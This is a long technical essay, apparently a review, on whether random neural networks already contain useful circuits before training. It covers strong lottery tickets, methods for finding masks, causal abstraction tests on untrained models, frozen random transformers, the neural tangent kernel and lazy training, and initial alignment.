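The same ten random numbers that give 0.37 under one mask give other values under other masks, so the numbers alone don't single out 0.37. About six of the 1,024 masks work, so choosing one of them adds log₂(1,024/6), or about 7.4 bits of information. Stating the target weight directly, to within 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, takes about 6.6 bits, enough to choose one of 100 intervals. Describing the weight through a mask therefore saves no information compared with stating it directly.

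The same holds for whole networks. A random network with N weights has 2ᴺ masks. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, and if each can take about 1/ε distinguishable values, there are roughly (1/ε) to the power d² different targets. Every target needs its own mask, so N must be at least about d² × log₂(1/ε). Pensia and colleagues made this argument rigorous and showed that the width their construction uses is close to the minimum for networks of fixed depth. The lower bound holds for any distribution of random weights, because it depends only on the number of masks.

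A random network contains far fewer small networks if the mask can delete only whole neurons, so that each surviving neuron keeps all its random incoming weights. Malach and colleagues found that, in a network with one hidden layer, choosing such a mask is equivalent to training only the output weights and leaving the rest random. Earlier work had shown that training only the output weights can require either the number of neurons or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even to imitate a single ReLU neuron.

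A random network with the same depth as the target must also be very large to contain a copy of it, since there are no extra routes to add up. Fischer and Burkholz (2021) calculated in *Plant 'n' Seek* that if a target neuron has k incoming weights and each must match to within ε, a given random neuron matches with a probability of about εᵏ. For five weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is one in ten billion. This shows how little of a particular small network a random one contains until a mask combines the pieces. It is not an estimate of how rare useful neurons are, because real circuits can tolerate larger errors and many different circuits may do the same job.

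### Finding the mask

Finding the mask is manageable if the target network is already known. Pensia and colleagues took a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights and supplied about 21 random numbers for each weight. A solver searched for the subset whose sum was closest to each weight. This took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the resulting network kept the original accuracy of 97.19%. Kumar and colleagues report that the subset sums for a network the size of ResNet-50, with 25 million weights stored at low precision, take about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. But both calculations start from finished weights, whereas training has to find a solution from data.

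In the worst case, finding the best mask without a target network to copy is at least as hard as finding the best weights, so the existence of strong tickets doesn't make learning easier. Malach and colleagues showed that a random three-layer network contains a copy of any small two-layer network. A fast algorithm that always found the best mask would therefore also find the best two-layer network for any set of data, which is believed to be computationally intractable in general. Training weights is just as hard in theory, yet gradient descent usually works on real data.

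A search over masks can also face a coordination barrier. In the two-part example with output ab, suppose both parts have useful random values but the current mask deletes them both. Neither score then changes, for the same reason that neither part can grow when both start at zero, even though restoring both parts would complete the circuit. Edge-popup usually avoids this because it starts with a large random share of the weights switched on, so many routes are already complete.

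Fischer and Burkholz tested how well existing pruning methods find a small network that is known to be present in a larger one. They designed very sparse networks for several tasks, such as classifying points by which ring they lie in, and hid each one inside a large random network. They planted it where the random neurons most closely resembled its own, and scaled the planted weights so that they would not stand out by size. They then ran several standard pruning methods, most of which score each weight using gradients or the weight's size.

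None of the methods recovered good tickets before training. The simplest task was to reproduce a single ReLU unit, which takes only one chain of positive weights through the network. In a network with five layers, one chain in 32 qualifies, so random guessing has a fair chance, but the methods still did not find the sparsest solution. Fischer and Burkholz concluded that the algorithms were at fault, since good sparse tickets certainly existed. The result also shows that a random network can contain a complete circuit that methods for finding useful weights fail to identify. One likely reason is that thousands of other random weights affect the output at the same time.

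Search methods have improved since. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) multiplies each frozen weight by a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, which gives the loss a usable gradient. This method removed 90.5% of the weights from a random Wide ResNet-50 and reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Edge-popup had to keep half the weights to reach the same accuracy. In Swin-T, an image transformer, an untrained subnetwork scored 80%, compared with 87% for the trained model. Edge-popup can be unreliable even on easy problems. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) reports that edge-popup's average accuracy was noticeably below that of ordinary training on every small dataset tested.

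Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, trace much of this unreliability to one setting, the share of each layer that edge-popup keeps. These shares must be chosen in advance, and even a network with 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million combinations of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on the shares chosen.

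Their method, double-scoring, lets the search determine how many weights to keep in each layer. It pairs the layer's n weights with n dummy weights that are always zero, scores them all and keeps the top half. Keeping a dummy has no effect on the network, so the fixed share of one half no longer rules out any mask. For example, the search can keep just 30 of 100 real weights by also keeping 70 dummies. It takes about as much compute as ordinary training.

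On Fashion-MNIST, double-scoring found untrained subnetworks that reached 82.7% accuracy with 81.3% of the weights deleted. With 90% deleted, edge-popup reached 77.7% and double-scoring reached 78.0%, so double-scoring's main advantage is that it finds a suitable sparsity without trial and error. The networks tested were small, and Christopherson and colleagues do not claim that the method always finds the best mask.

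They also trained the surviving weights afterwards, which gives some evidence of whether a strong ticket is a useful starting point for ordinary training. The double-scoring subnetworks improved only slightly, from about 82.5% to 83.4%. Two older methods, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients at initialization to choose a mask. Their subnetworks started at roughly 10%, no better than guessing, but also scored above 83% after training. The strong tickets may have reached that accuracy faster, but on this task they ended up hardly more accurate than subnetworks that started at chance.

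## What does it mean for a circuit to be present before training?

Strong tickets are present in a random network in the sense that the right mask would uncover them. People also call a circuit present when a simple calculation on the neurons' values would give its answer, when it already affects the network's output, or merely when someone can describe the network as computing it. Not all of these kinds of presence would help training get past a coordination barrier.

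A very small network shows the differences. Suppose it reads two numbers, x and y, and the correct output is x. Its random weights give two neurons these values (leaving out the nonlinear rule):

h₁ = 0.6x + 0.5y

h₂ = 0.4x − 0.5y

Neither neuron computes x alone, but x is present in four senses:

- Under a mask: if somebody deletes the two weights attached to y, both neurons respond only to x.
- As a readable signal: the weighted sum h₁ + h₂ equals x, with nothing deleted.
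- As an active part: if the network's output happens to be 0.01h₁ + 0.01h₂, it already equals 0.01x, which is slightly better than an output of zero.
- Under a description: every input gives a different pair of neuron values, so somebody could write a table that lists the x belonging to each pair.

A table would work just as well for the product of x and y, or for whether the third decimal digit of x is odd. In this last sense, the network computes any function of its inputs, but only because the table supplies all the answers.

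### The dog-detector exchange

Much of a 2021 online discussion about lottery tickets was about which of these senses matters. Wentworth had doubted that today's networks contain dog-recognising circuits at initialization, because even a very large network is small compared with the number of possible circuits. A commenter replied that researchers had already found something like this, citing the learned masks of Zhou and colleagues.

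Wentworth answered that he meant a neuron that reliably responds to dogs in the unpruned network. The neurons in a masked subnetwork do not respond to dogs before pruning, because they are still connected to everything else. Deleting those connections changes what the neurons compute, so he considered pruning itself a form of optimization. If none of the neurons correlates noticeably with dogs before pruning, nothing leads SGD to strengthen them. But he thought very small circuits, such as edge detectors, might be present from the start.

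Another participant objected that the strong ticket theorems weaken the counting argument, since they require only a random network modestly larger than the circuit. But the participant was unsure whether a circuit present at the start is also easy for gradient descent to find.

To show why masks prove so little, Wentworth described a network in which every pair of neurons has many parallel connections, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A mask can give any pair almost any total weight by keeping some of these connections and removing the rest. The right mask can therefore turn this network into any circuit with the same number of neurons. Yet every pair starts with the same connections, and Wentworth thought it wrong to say that the network contained anything useful.

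A small change to his example shows that gradient descent can fail completely in a network like this. If each weight is paired with its negative, so that masks can produce negative totals too, the parallel connections between two neurons cancel out before any masking. An intermediate neuron then receives no signal, so the gradient on its outgoing connections is zero. Its outgoing connections also cancel, so the gradient on its incoming connections is zero too. The network is at the same saddle point as in the two-number example, even though masking can produce any circuit of its size.

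A commenter replied that this is why developers need random weights. In a random network, each connection belongs to many subcircuits, some helpful and some harmful, and its gradient roughly measures whether it contributes more to the helpful ones or the harmful ones. This is a reasonable defence of random starts, but it assumes that these subcircuits already affect the output, which a mask can't guarantee.

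The participants came closer to agreement on weighted sums. One suggested that gradient descent could easily find a weighted sum of neurons that responds to dogs, even if no single neuron does. Wentworth accepted that the right standard lies somewhere between a single neuron and pruning, and preferred to define it by what small changes to all the weights can reach.

The point about weighted sums is easy to prove in a simple case. Suppose the target t is a weighted sum of neurons, t = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …. If we multiply both sides by t and average over the training examples, the left side becomes the average of t², which is positive, so at least one neuron must have a nonzero average product with the target. If the output weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, that neuron's output weight has a nonzero gradient. With the neurons held fixed, this loss also has no saddle points,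 so training the output weights alone will eventually find the signal, though it may take a long time if the signal is faint.

### Neurons that prefer faces

Experiments can partly answer whether random networks contain anything like a detector neuron. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) examined 100 random image networks for units that respond more strongly to faces than to other images. In the fifth layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units did, or about 0.6%. At the significance level used (P < 0.001), chance alone would make about 43 units appear to respond differently to faces and other images, and only half of those would favour faces. Face-selective units were much rarer in the first two layers.

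However, a higher average response is a much weaker property than reliable detection. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) used a stricter standard, under which a unit had to respond more to faces than to each of several other categories, including bodies, scenes and objects, by a margin that would arise by chance about seven times in a trillion. It found such units in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

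These results support Wentworth's doubt about reliable detectors. But training can start without a reliable detector, because gradient descent can strengthen even a slight preference for faces. The harder cases are circuits in which no single neuron carries even a weak useful signal until after several steps of computation.

### Rocks and finite-state machines

In a related thread on whether random networks contain deceptive circuits, a commenter said that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, because if the rock is viewed as a giant mixture of computations, some of them surely implement such an agent.

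Philosophers had already argued this way about rocks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and its states in the other three minutes B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between A and B would.

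Chalmers replied that an implementation must also behave correctly in situations that didn't occur. A real machine in state A would move to B however it had reached A, and its rules also cover states it never enters on a particular run. Putnam's labels guarantee neither. But these conditions were too easy to meet, since a rock with a reliable clock and a dial inside it would satisfy them for every machine without inputs. Chalmers therefore also required the machine's state to have several parts that vary independently, each matched to a separate region of the physical system. Bishop later defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, about the sequence of states in a single run, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002).

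Chalmers's first condition applies directly to training, because a gradient depends on what the network would do if a weight were slightly different. Labels that fit only what the network actually did give no information about this, so gradient descent can't strengthen a circuit that exists only under such labels.

### Structure tests that untrained networks pass

Modern methods for finding algorithms in networks test what would have happened if part of a network's internal state had been different. In one of them, causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and a map that matches its variables to parts of that state. They then run the network on one input, replace one of those parts with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

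The result depends heavily on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's state, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof has further conditions, which they consider realistic. The main ones are that different inputs always lead to different internal states, that each layer has states that produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

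In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even networks that could not do the task passed the test. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. With flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialized models of every size they tested. The largest, with 410 million weights, began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly throughout training.

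This is possible because a random network keeps nearly all the information in its input, so a powerful enough map can compute the answer itself. But the maps in these experiments had limits. On another task, comparing vectors, they fitted one algorithm to a random network more than 80% of the time, but stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that had to copy a whole vector, even in a trained network. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were too small.

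When the maps were restricted to linear ones, which can only form weighted sums, the algorithm for the sentence task was not present before training. The maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and the fit improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They are still willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under a complicated map, since the map shows how someone could in principle control the network's behaviour. But they argue that "not just any mapping from system to algorithm will do" for predicting how a system will handle new inputs or what it will learn next. For that, the algorithm's variables need to correspond to parts that the system itself works with. Coordination barriers concern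 further learning, so this stricter standard applies here.

Sparse autoencoders, another widely used tool, can also give untrained networks high scores. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. To score a feature automatically, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes an explanation of it, then uses the explanation to judge whether the active words are marked correctly in other passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to trained and random versions of Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

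The scores were often similar for the two, especially in the larger models. They fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random code every time it occurred. Heap and colleagues suggest that the above-chance scores may reflect structure in the text itself, which random layers preserve or even sharpen.

The random and trained models still had different kinds of features. In the random models, each feature tended to respond to one token or a handful, in every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would. A random transformer therefore contains readable signals, but they mostly record which token the model has just read. Some circuits need this information, but the input already contained it.

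### What frozen random transformers can do

The best evidence that random weights hold something more useful comes from *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024). They froze all the middle layers of a transformer at their random values and trained only the embeddings, which represent each token and its position as lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final internal state into predictions.

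They used four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it reads up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then sees one marker again and must give its value. Decimal addition uses ten-digit numbers, and parenthesis balancing asks whether every bracket in a sequence has a partner. The models had two layers, and the table gives median accuracy over ten random starts:

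| Task | Output layer trained, width 1,024 | Both ends trained, width 16 | Both ends trained, width 1,024 | Everything trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 17.7% | 7.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

Training only the output layer tests whether a weighted sum of the final neurons already gives the answers. With random embeddings, it mostly did not. When the embeddings were trained as well, the same kind of frozen layers solved every task if they were wide enough.

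The needle task is especially relevant because it requires the same two steps as the induction head circuit. In a random transformer trained in this way, one head in the first layer made each value attend to its marker, and a head in the second layer made the final marker attend to the matching value. Both heads kept their random initial weights, but training produced an encoding of the tokens that made the two heads work together.

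The embeddings account for part of the success, much as a mask does. For modular addition, they arranged the numbers in circles, a pattern that also appears in fully trained models and reflects the structure of the problem. But the parenthesis task has only four tokens, so its embeddings have much less room to store a solution. Unlike the masks for strong tickets, embeddings are a normal part of training. Ordinary gradient descent found the right ones by passing gradients back through the frozen layers, so training could find a way to use the two heads.

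Zhong and Andreas attribute the result to what they call subspace selection. The trained embeddings confine the network's internal states to a few directions, along which the random layers happen to compute something suitable. For modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation after the first layer, compared with only 3% for the ten most variable neurons. The computation was spread over many neurons, so it was not the kind of small subnetwork that pruning is used to find.

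This works only for computations that need few directions. Transformers with frozen middle layers memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, while fully trained ones of the same size memorised 80.5%. On a collection of simple children's stories, a frozen model of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32. Full training at width 512 brought the loss down to 1.35. Adding more random layers did not help. Zhong and Andreas also trained random transformers to imitate smaller random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32.

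A wide random transformer thus already contains small computations that gradient descent can use, including some with two parts that depend on each other. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops these computations further or uses different ones. When every layer can change, training does not need to rely on what the middle layers could already do.

### A part that training can strengthen

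For a coordination barrier, a part already in the network matters only if gradient descent would strengthen it. A part is usefully present if a small increase in its strength, with everything else held fixed, lowers the loss. For a part with strength p and a loss L, this means that ∂L/∂p is negative at the network's current weights.

In the two-number example, both parts pass this test if they start at 0.01 but fail if they start at zero. Intermediate neurons in the network of cancelling parallel connections fail it, although a mask could turn them into any circuit. A readable signal passes once the output layer gives it a positive weight, which training can produce starting from zero. A table that matches internal states to answers fails because it is not part of the network, so training cannot strengthen it.

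Passing the test does not show that the network contains a weak copy of a particular circuit. Strengthening an arbitrary component in a random network is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A component counts as a weak version of a circuit's part only if it lowers the loss by doing some of the job it would do in the finished circuit. The test also does not show how quickly a part will grow. If a circuit's output is the product of three strengths and each starts at 0.01, all three pass, but the gradient on each is only about 0.0001.

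The result can also change during training. In the earlier case with a = 0.02 and b = −0.01, a fails at first but passes once b crosses zero. Similarly, the last part of the circuit that Muşat and colleagues studied fails until the other two begin to work. The parts therefore don't all have to be useful at a random start, as long as some part can improve at each stage and its improvement gives the next one a gradient.

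## Does training only choose among small adjustments of the starting network?

If small changes to all the weights determine what a network usefully contains, training could be choosing among functions instead of subnetworks. Wentworth proposed this in 2021 as a replacement for the original lottery ticket idea. In his version, a random network has a huge family of functions, one for each small adjustment of its weights, and training picks one that fits the data. There is no coordination barrier within this family. However, language models trained from scratch leave the family very early in training, and many-part functions would be hard to learn if the models stayed in it.

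### Functions as tickets

Let θ₀ be the list of starting weights, Δθ the list of changes that training makes to them, and f(x, θ) the network's output for an input x when its weights are θ. If the changes are small enough, the output after training is close to

f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · df/dθ

The first term is the untrained network's output. The derivative df/dθ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is how fast the output for x would change if that weight moved away from its starting value. The dot means that we multiply each weight's change by its entry and add up the results. The formula is therefore a fixed function plus a weighted sum of other fixed functions, one per weight, with the entries of Δθ as coefficients.

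The tangent space is the set of functions of this form for all possible Δθ. It is named after the tangent to a curve, a straight line that touches the curve at one point. A large Δθ still gives a function in the tangent space, but the real network with its weights changed by Δθ may compute a quite different function.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for the tangent space of a network with one hidden layer. Changing the output weights adds a weighted sum of the random neurons' values. Changing a neuron's incoming weights adds terms that multiply each input by the slope of the neuron's nonlinear rule, which for ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. The tangent space therefore contains every function that a weighted sum of the final neurons can compute, and many others.

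Wentworth's tickets are the functions in this space rather than subnetworks. He relied on research suggesting that the weights of large networks move so little in training that the linear formula stays accurate. Training would then amount to solving linear equations, one per training example, for the entries of Δθ. When a network has more weights than examples, these equations have many solutions, and Wentworth thought that SGD in effect picks one at random. A commenter suggested testing the idea directly by finding the best function in a random network's tangent space and checking whether it performs as well as a network trained in the ordinary way.

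### Why no part waits for another

In the two-number example, where the output is ab and the target is s, the linear formula gives an output of

a₀b₀ + b₀Δa + a₀Δb

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. Gradient descent on this linear model changes a at the rate b₀(s − output) and b at the rate a₀(s − output). These look like the equations for the real network, but a₀ and b₀ never change, so neither part has to wait for the other to grow. The linear formula leaves out only the product ΔaΔb, which is the one term that needs both changes at once.

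The same holds for any number of weights. With squared loss, the linear model's loss is

½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ₀) − Δθ · df/dθ)²

where the sum runs over the training examples, yᵢ is the correct output for example xᵢ, and df/dθ is the list of derivatives for that example. Each bracket is linear in Δθ, so the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. It has no saddle points, and any minimum is as low as every other. If some Δθ fits all the examples, going a tenth of the way there removes a tenth of the error on each of them. By contrast, half of a two-part circuit may remove no error at all. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, point out that the linear model is also convex under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

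Convexity doesn't guarantee that a good solution exists. If a₀ and b₀ are both zero, the linear model's output is zero for every choice of Δa and Δb. Its loss is then constant, and therefore still convex. But any nonzero target lies outside the tangent space, so no choice of Δa and Δb can fit it.

When the parts are faint, the linear model has a solution, but it doesn't work in the real network. Suppose a₀ = b₀ = 0.01 and the target is 1. The linear model's output is 0.0001 + 0.01Δa + 0.01Δb, so each factor has to move by about 50. In the real network, setting both factors to about 50 gives an output of about 2,500. The real solution is a = b = 1, and training reaches it only because each factor speeds up the other's growth, an effect the linear model leaves out.

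The linear model works much better when many parts of ordinary size contribute to the output. Suppose the output is the sum of N products aᵢbᵢ, divided by √N, where the factors are random numbers of typical size 1. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so dividing by √N keeps the starting output at about size 1 for any N. In the linear model, the smallest change that raises the output by 1 moves each aᵢ by bᵢ/(2√N) and each bᵢ by aᵢ/(2√N).

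If N is 10,000, a typical factor moves by only 0.005, but 20,000 such changes all push the output in the same direction. The terms the linear formula leaves out would add up to about 0.0025 even if they all had the same sign, so the real network's output almost exactly matches the linear model's prediction.

The barrier disappears here because every factor already has a partner of ordinary size, so training doesn't have to assemble anything. It adjusts all the pairs slightly. This differs from amplifying a faint circuit, because no single pair grows into a strong one.

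### The neural tangent kernel

Very wide networks can behave like the example with many products. Researchers usually analyse them with the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of their lists of derivatives. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. With squared loss and very small steps, the output for x changes at a rate equal to the sum of K(x, xᵢ) times the remaining error on xᵢ, taken over all training examples xᵢ.

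*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this process can correct every possible pattern of errors on the training examples when the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples is positive definite. This means that no example's list of derivatives is a weighted sum of the others.

The kernel normally changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the weights. In a very wide network with outputs scaled as in the example above, it barely changes, which researchers call the lazy regime. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that, in this regime, the gap between the network and its linear model stays small throughout training and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. The theorem covers training with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

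The result depends on the scaling as well as the width. If we divide the sum of products by N instead of √N, each factor has to move by about half its partner's size to raise the output by 1, however large N is. The weights then change substantially, and the linear formula may not hold. Scalings like this allow feature learning, in which training changes what the hidden neurons respond to.

The physicists' notes *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) object that with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how it learns, and conclude that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes part of this, reporting that hidden features did change in a two-layer ReLU network trained on text in the lazy regime. But as long as the linear formula holds, the network can still learn only functions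 that were available at the start.

### What the linear regime costs in data

Fixed derivatives make the search easy, but they also prevent the network from adapting its neurons to the task. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers and the correct output is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 possible groups of three. A network that can learn features may be able to adjust some neurons to respond mainly to the three numbers that matter. In the linear regime, the kernel of a standard fully connected network treats every group of three the same, so only the training data can distinguish the right one.

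Ghorbani and colleagues calculated how much data this takes when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, a kernel method of this kind can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less. A product of three different inputs has no part of degree 2 or less, so the linear model does no better than a constant guess until it has about d³ examples. That is a million examples when d is 100 and a billion when d is 1,000. A product of k different inputs requires about dᵏ examples.

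The number of examples needed depends on the polynomial's degree, not just on how many inputs it uses. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x₁³ − 3x₁, which uses a single input but also needs about d³ examples. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) cites the same kind of limit and attributes it to the kernel's inability to learn new features.

Even with unlimited data, the linear model needs many neurons. With far fewer than d² neurons, it cannot fit a target whose parts all have degree 3 or higher. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues with 30 and 50 inputs, linearized networks did no better than a constant guess on a cubic function. A network of the same type did much better when the researchers chose its neurons to suit the target, so the architecture could represent the function.

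That comparison shows only that a good network exists, but in some cases gradient descent also finds one. If the target is the output of a single neuron, a network with one hidden neuron can learn it from roughly d log d examples, or about 460 when d is 100. The corresponding kernel method still has a substantial error even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) studies a smaller departure from the linear model, adding the quadratic term of the expansion, which contains products such as ΔaΔb. It shows that the linear and quadratic terms can each learn part of a target.

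These limits are milder when the inputs vary more along the directions that the target depends on. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) studies targets that depend on only d₀ of the d input dimensions, where the inputs vary r times as much along those d₀ directions as along the others. The amount of data needed then depends on an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². With 1,000 input dimensions, 10 relevant directions and r = 10, the effective dimension is 10. Learning a cubic function then takes on the order of a thousand examples instead of a billion.

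Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST. On the original pictures, kernel methods and linearized networks were about as accurate as an ordinary two-layer network. When the researchers added noise to the fine detail, which matters little for recognising clothes, the linear methods lost accuracy rapidly and the ordinary network lost much less. So a linear method's success on an easy dataset is weak evidence that it can handle a mechanism whose parts are hidden among many irrelevant ones.

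### How soon real networks leave the tangent space

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues ran a broader version of the commenter's test in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). They trained a ResNet-20 normally on CIFAR images for some number of epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and trained only the linear model. Starting the linear model at initialization gave at least three times the error of starting it after three or four epochs. The linear model matched full training only when they switched to it after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs.

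The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, when two copies of the network could still end up at different solutions, as in the earlier tests of rewinding. Real and linear training differed in this period even at very low learning rates, so large steps alone did not cause the difference.

The tangent-space hypothesis can't easily be defended by saying that these networks were too narrow, because greater width does not have the predicted effect in practice. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In theory, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to one over the width to keep training stable, and feature learning then fades away. But the best learning rates in practice shrink more like one over the square root of the width, so a network 100 times wider would use a rate about 10 times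 lower instead of 100 times lower.

The larger learning rates make the network's raw outputs grow with width, which would ruin training with squared loss. But cross-entropy converts the outputs into probabilities before using them, so the gradients stay bounded. Haas and colleagues proved that hidden layers can then keep learning features however wide the network is, and confirmed the pattern in experiments, including some on GPT models.

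Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, calculate that one simplified form of attention would need a width above 10²⁴ on MNIST to enter the kernel regime, where training makes only small adjustments to the starting network. In their design, training images attend to one another, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

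Depth can also push layers towards the lazy regime, and here the missing product term appears explicitly. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, consider a network of L layers, each of which adds its output to a running state h after multiplying it by L^(−α). In their simplest example, a layer's output is W₂W₁h, a product of two weights and the state. When training changes both weights, the layer's contribution changes by

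L^(−α) × (W₂ΔW₁ + W₁ΔW₂ + ΔW₁ΔW₂) × h

If α is ½, the weight changes must shrink as the network gets deeper, and the last term becomes negligible. If α is 1, the changes keep their size, and all three terms matter at any depth. Dey and colleagues compared the two settings in language models with about 1.5 billion weights outside the embeddings. With 32 layers, the loss was 2.286 for α = 1 and 2.326 for α = ½. With 179 layers, the gap was wider, with losses of 2.330 for α = 1 and 2.417 for α = ½.

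Some of that gap may come from poor tuning, since learning rates chosen for a shallow model suited deep ones only when α was 1. But *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) uses a different training algorithm and compares the best loss over a range of learning rates. There too, α = 1 is the only tested value for which greater depth consistently lowers the loss. Language models therefore seem to benefit from the interactions that the tangent space leaves out.

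In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far GPT-style models move from their starting point during pretraining. They found that both the weights and the internal states moved substantially away from their initial values, and concluded that lazy training could not explain their results.

The most precise evidence on timing comes from Meterez and colleagues, who trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the run and trained a linear approximation of each copy for another tenth. They measured how long the linear model predicted the fall in the real model's loss to within 10%. The table gives this period as a share of the whole run for three batch sizes (the number of text sequences per training step). The share can't exceed 10%, because each linear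 model was trained for only a tenth of the run.

| Training completed before linearization | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A linear model built around the network a tenth of the way through training was accurate for at most 0.3% of the run, or about 9 million tokens. The experiment did not include a linear model built around the random starting network, but the trend suggests that one would become inaccurate at least as quickly.

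### Choosing among adjustments of a trained network

The tangent space of a random network is therefore a poor description of the candidates available to a current language model during pretraining. But the same measurements support a narrower version of Wentworth's idea. Late in training, a model does choose among small adjustments of the network that earlier training has built. A whole run resembles a chain of such choices, and each choice changes the tangent space for the next. Together, these choices can build a network that was not among the small adjustments available at the start.

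Whether small adjustments can produce a circuit with several parts depends on what the network contains when the linear description becomes accurate. If earlier training has given the parts a useful strength for other reasons, a small adjustment may be enough to make them work together, and no part has to develop before the others can. If the parts are all still missing, the tangent space does not contain the circuit, as in the two-number example with a₀ = b₀ = 0.

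The linear description is most promising for fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a narrower task. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and finds that a linear model then approximates the result. The penalty keeps the model in the lazy regime, so the finding may not hold for fine-tuning that moves the weights further.

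## Must a trace of the target be present for learning to begin?

In the two-number example, training can start from almost any nonzero values. Ordinary random networks generally need more. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) proved in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* that some neuron must already correlate slightly with the target before training, or gradient descent will take impractically long to learn anything about it. This supports the view that training needs something to amplify. But the correlation shrinks very quickly as the target combines more inputs, so a random network may have almost nothing to amplify when the target has many parts.

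### Initial alignment

The paper calls its measure of this correlation initial alignment, or INAL (it has nothing to do with AI alignment). For a target f and a network with random starting weights w, the definition is

INAL = max over neurons v of E_w[ (E_x[ f(x) · v(x) ])² ]

The inner average, E_x, is the neuron's correlation with the target, which is the target's value times the neuron's output, averaged over the inputs x. The outer average, E_w, is the average of the squared correlation over random draws of the weights. Squaring keeps positive and negative correlations from canceling. INAL is the highest of these averages among the neurons. All the neurons in the first layer draw their weights from the same distribution, so they have the same average, and widening this layer doesn't raise its INAL.

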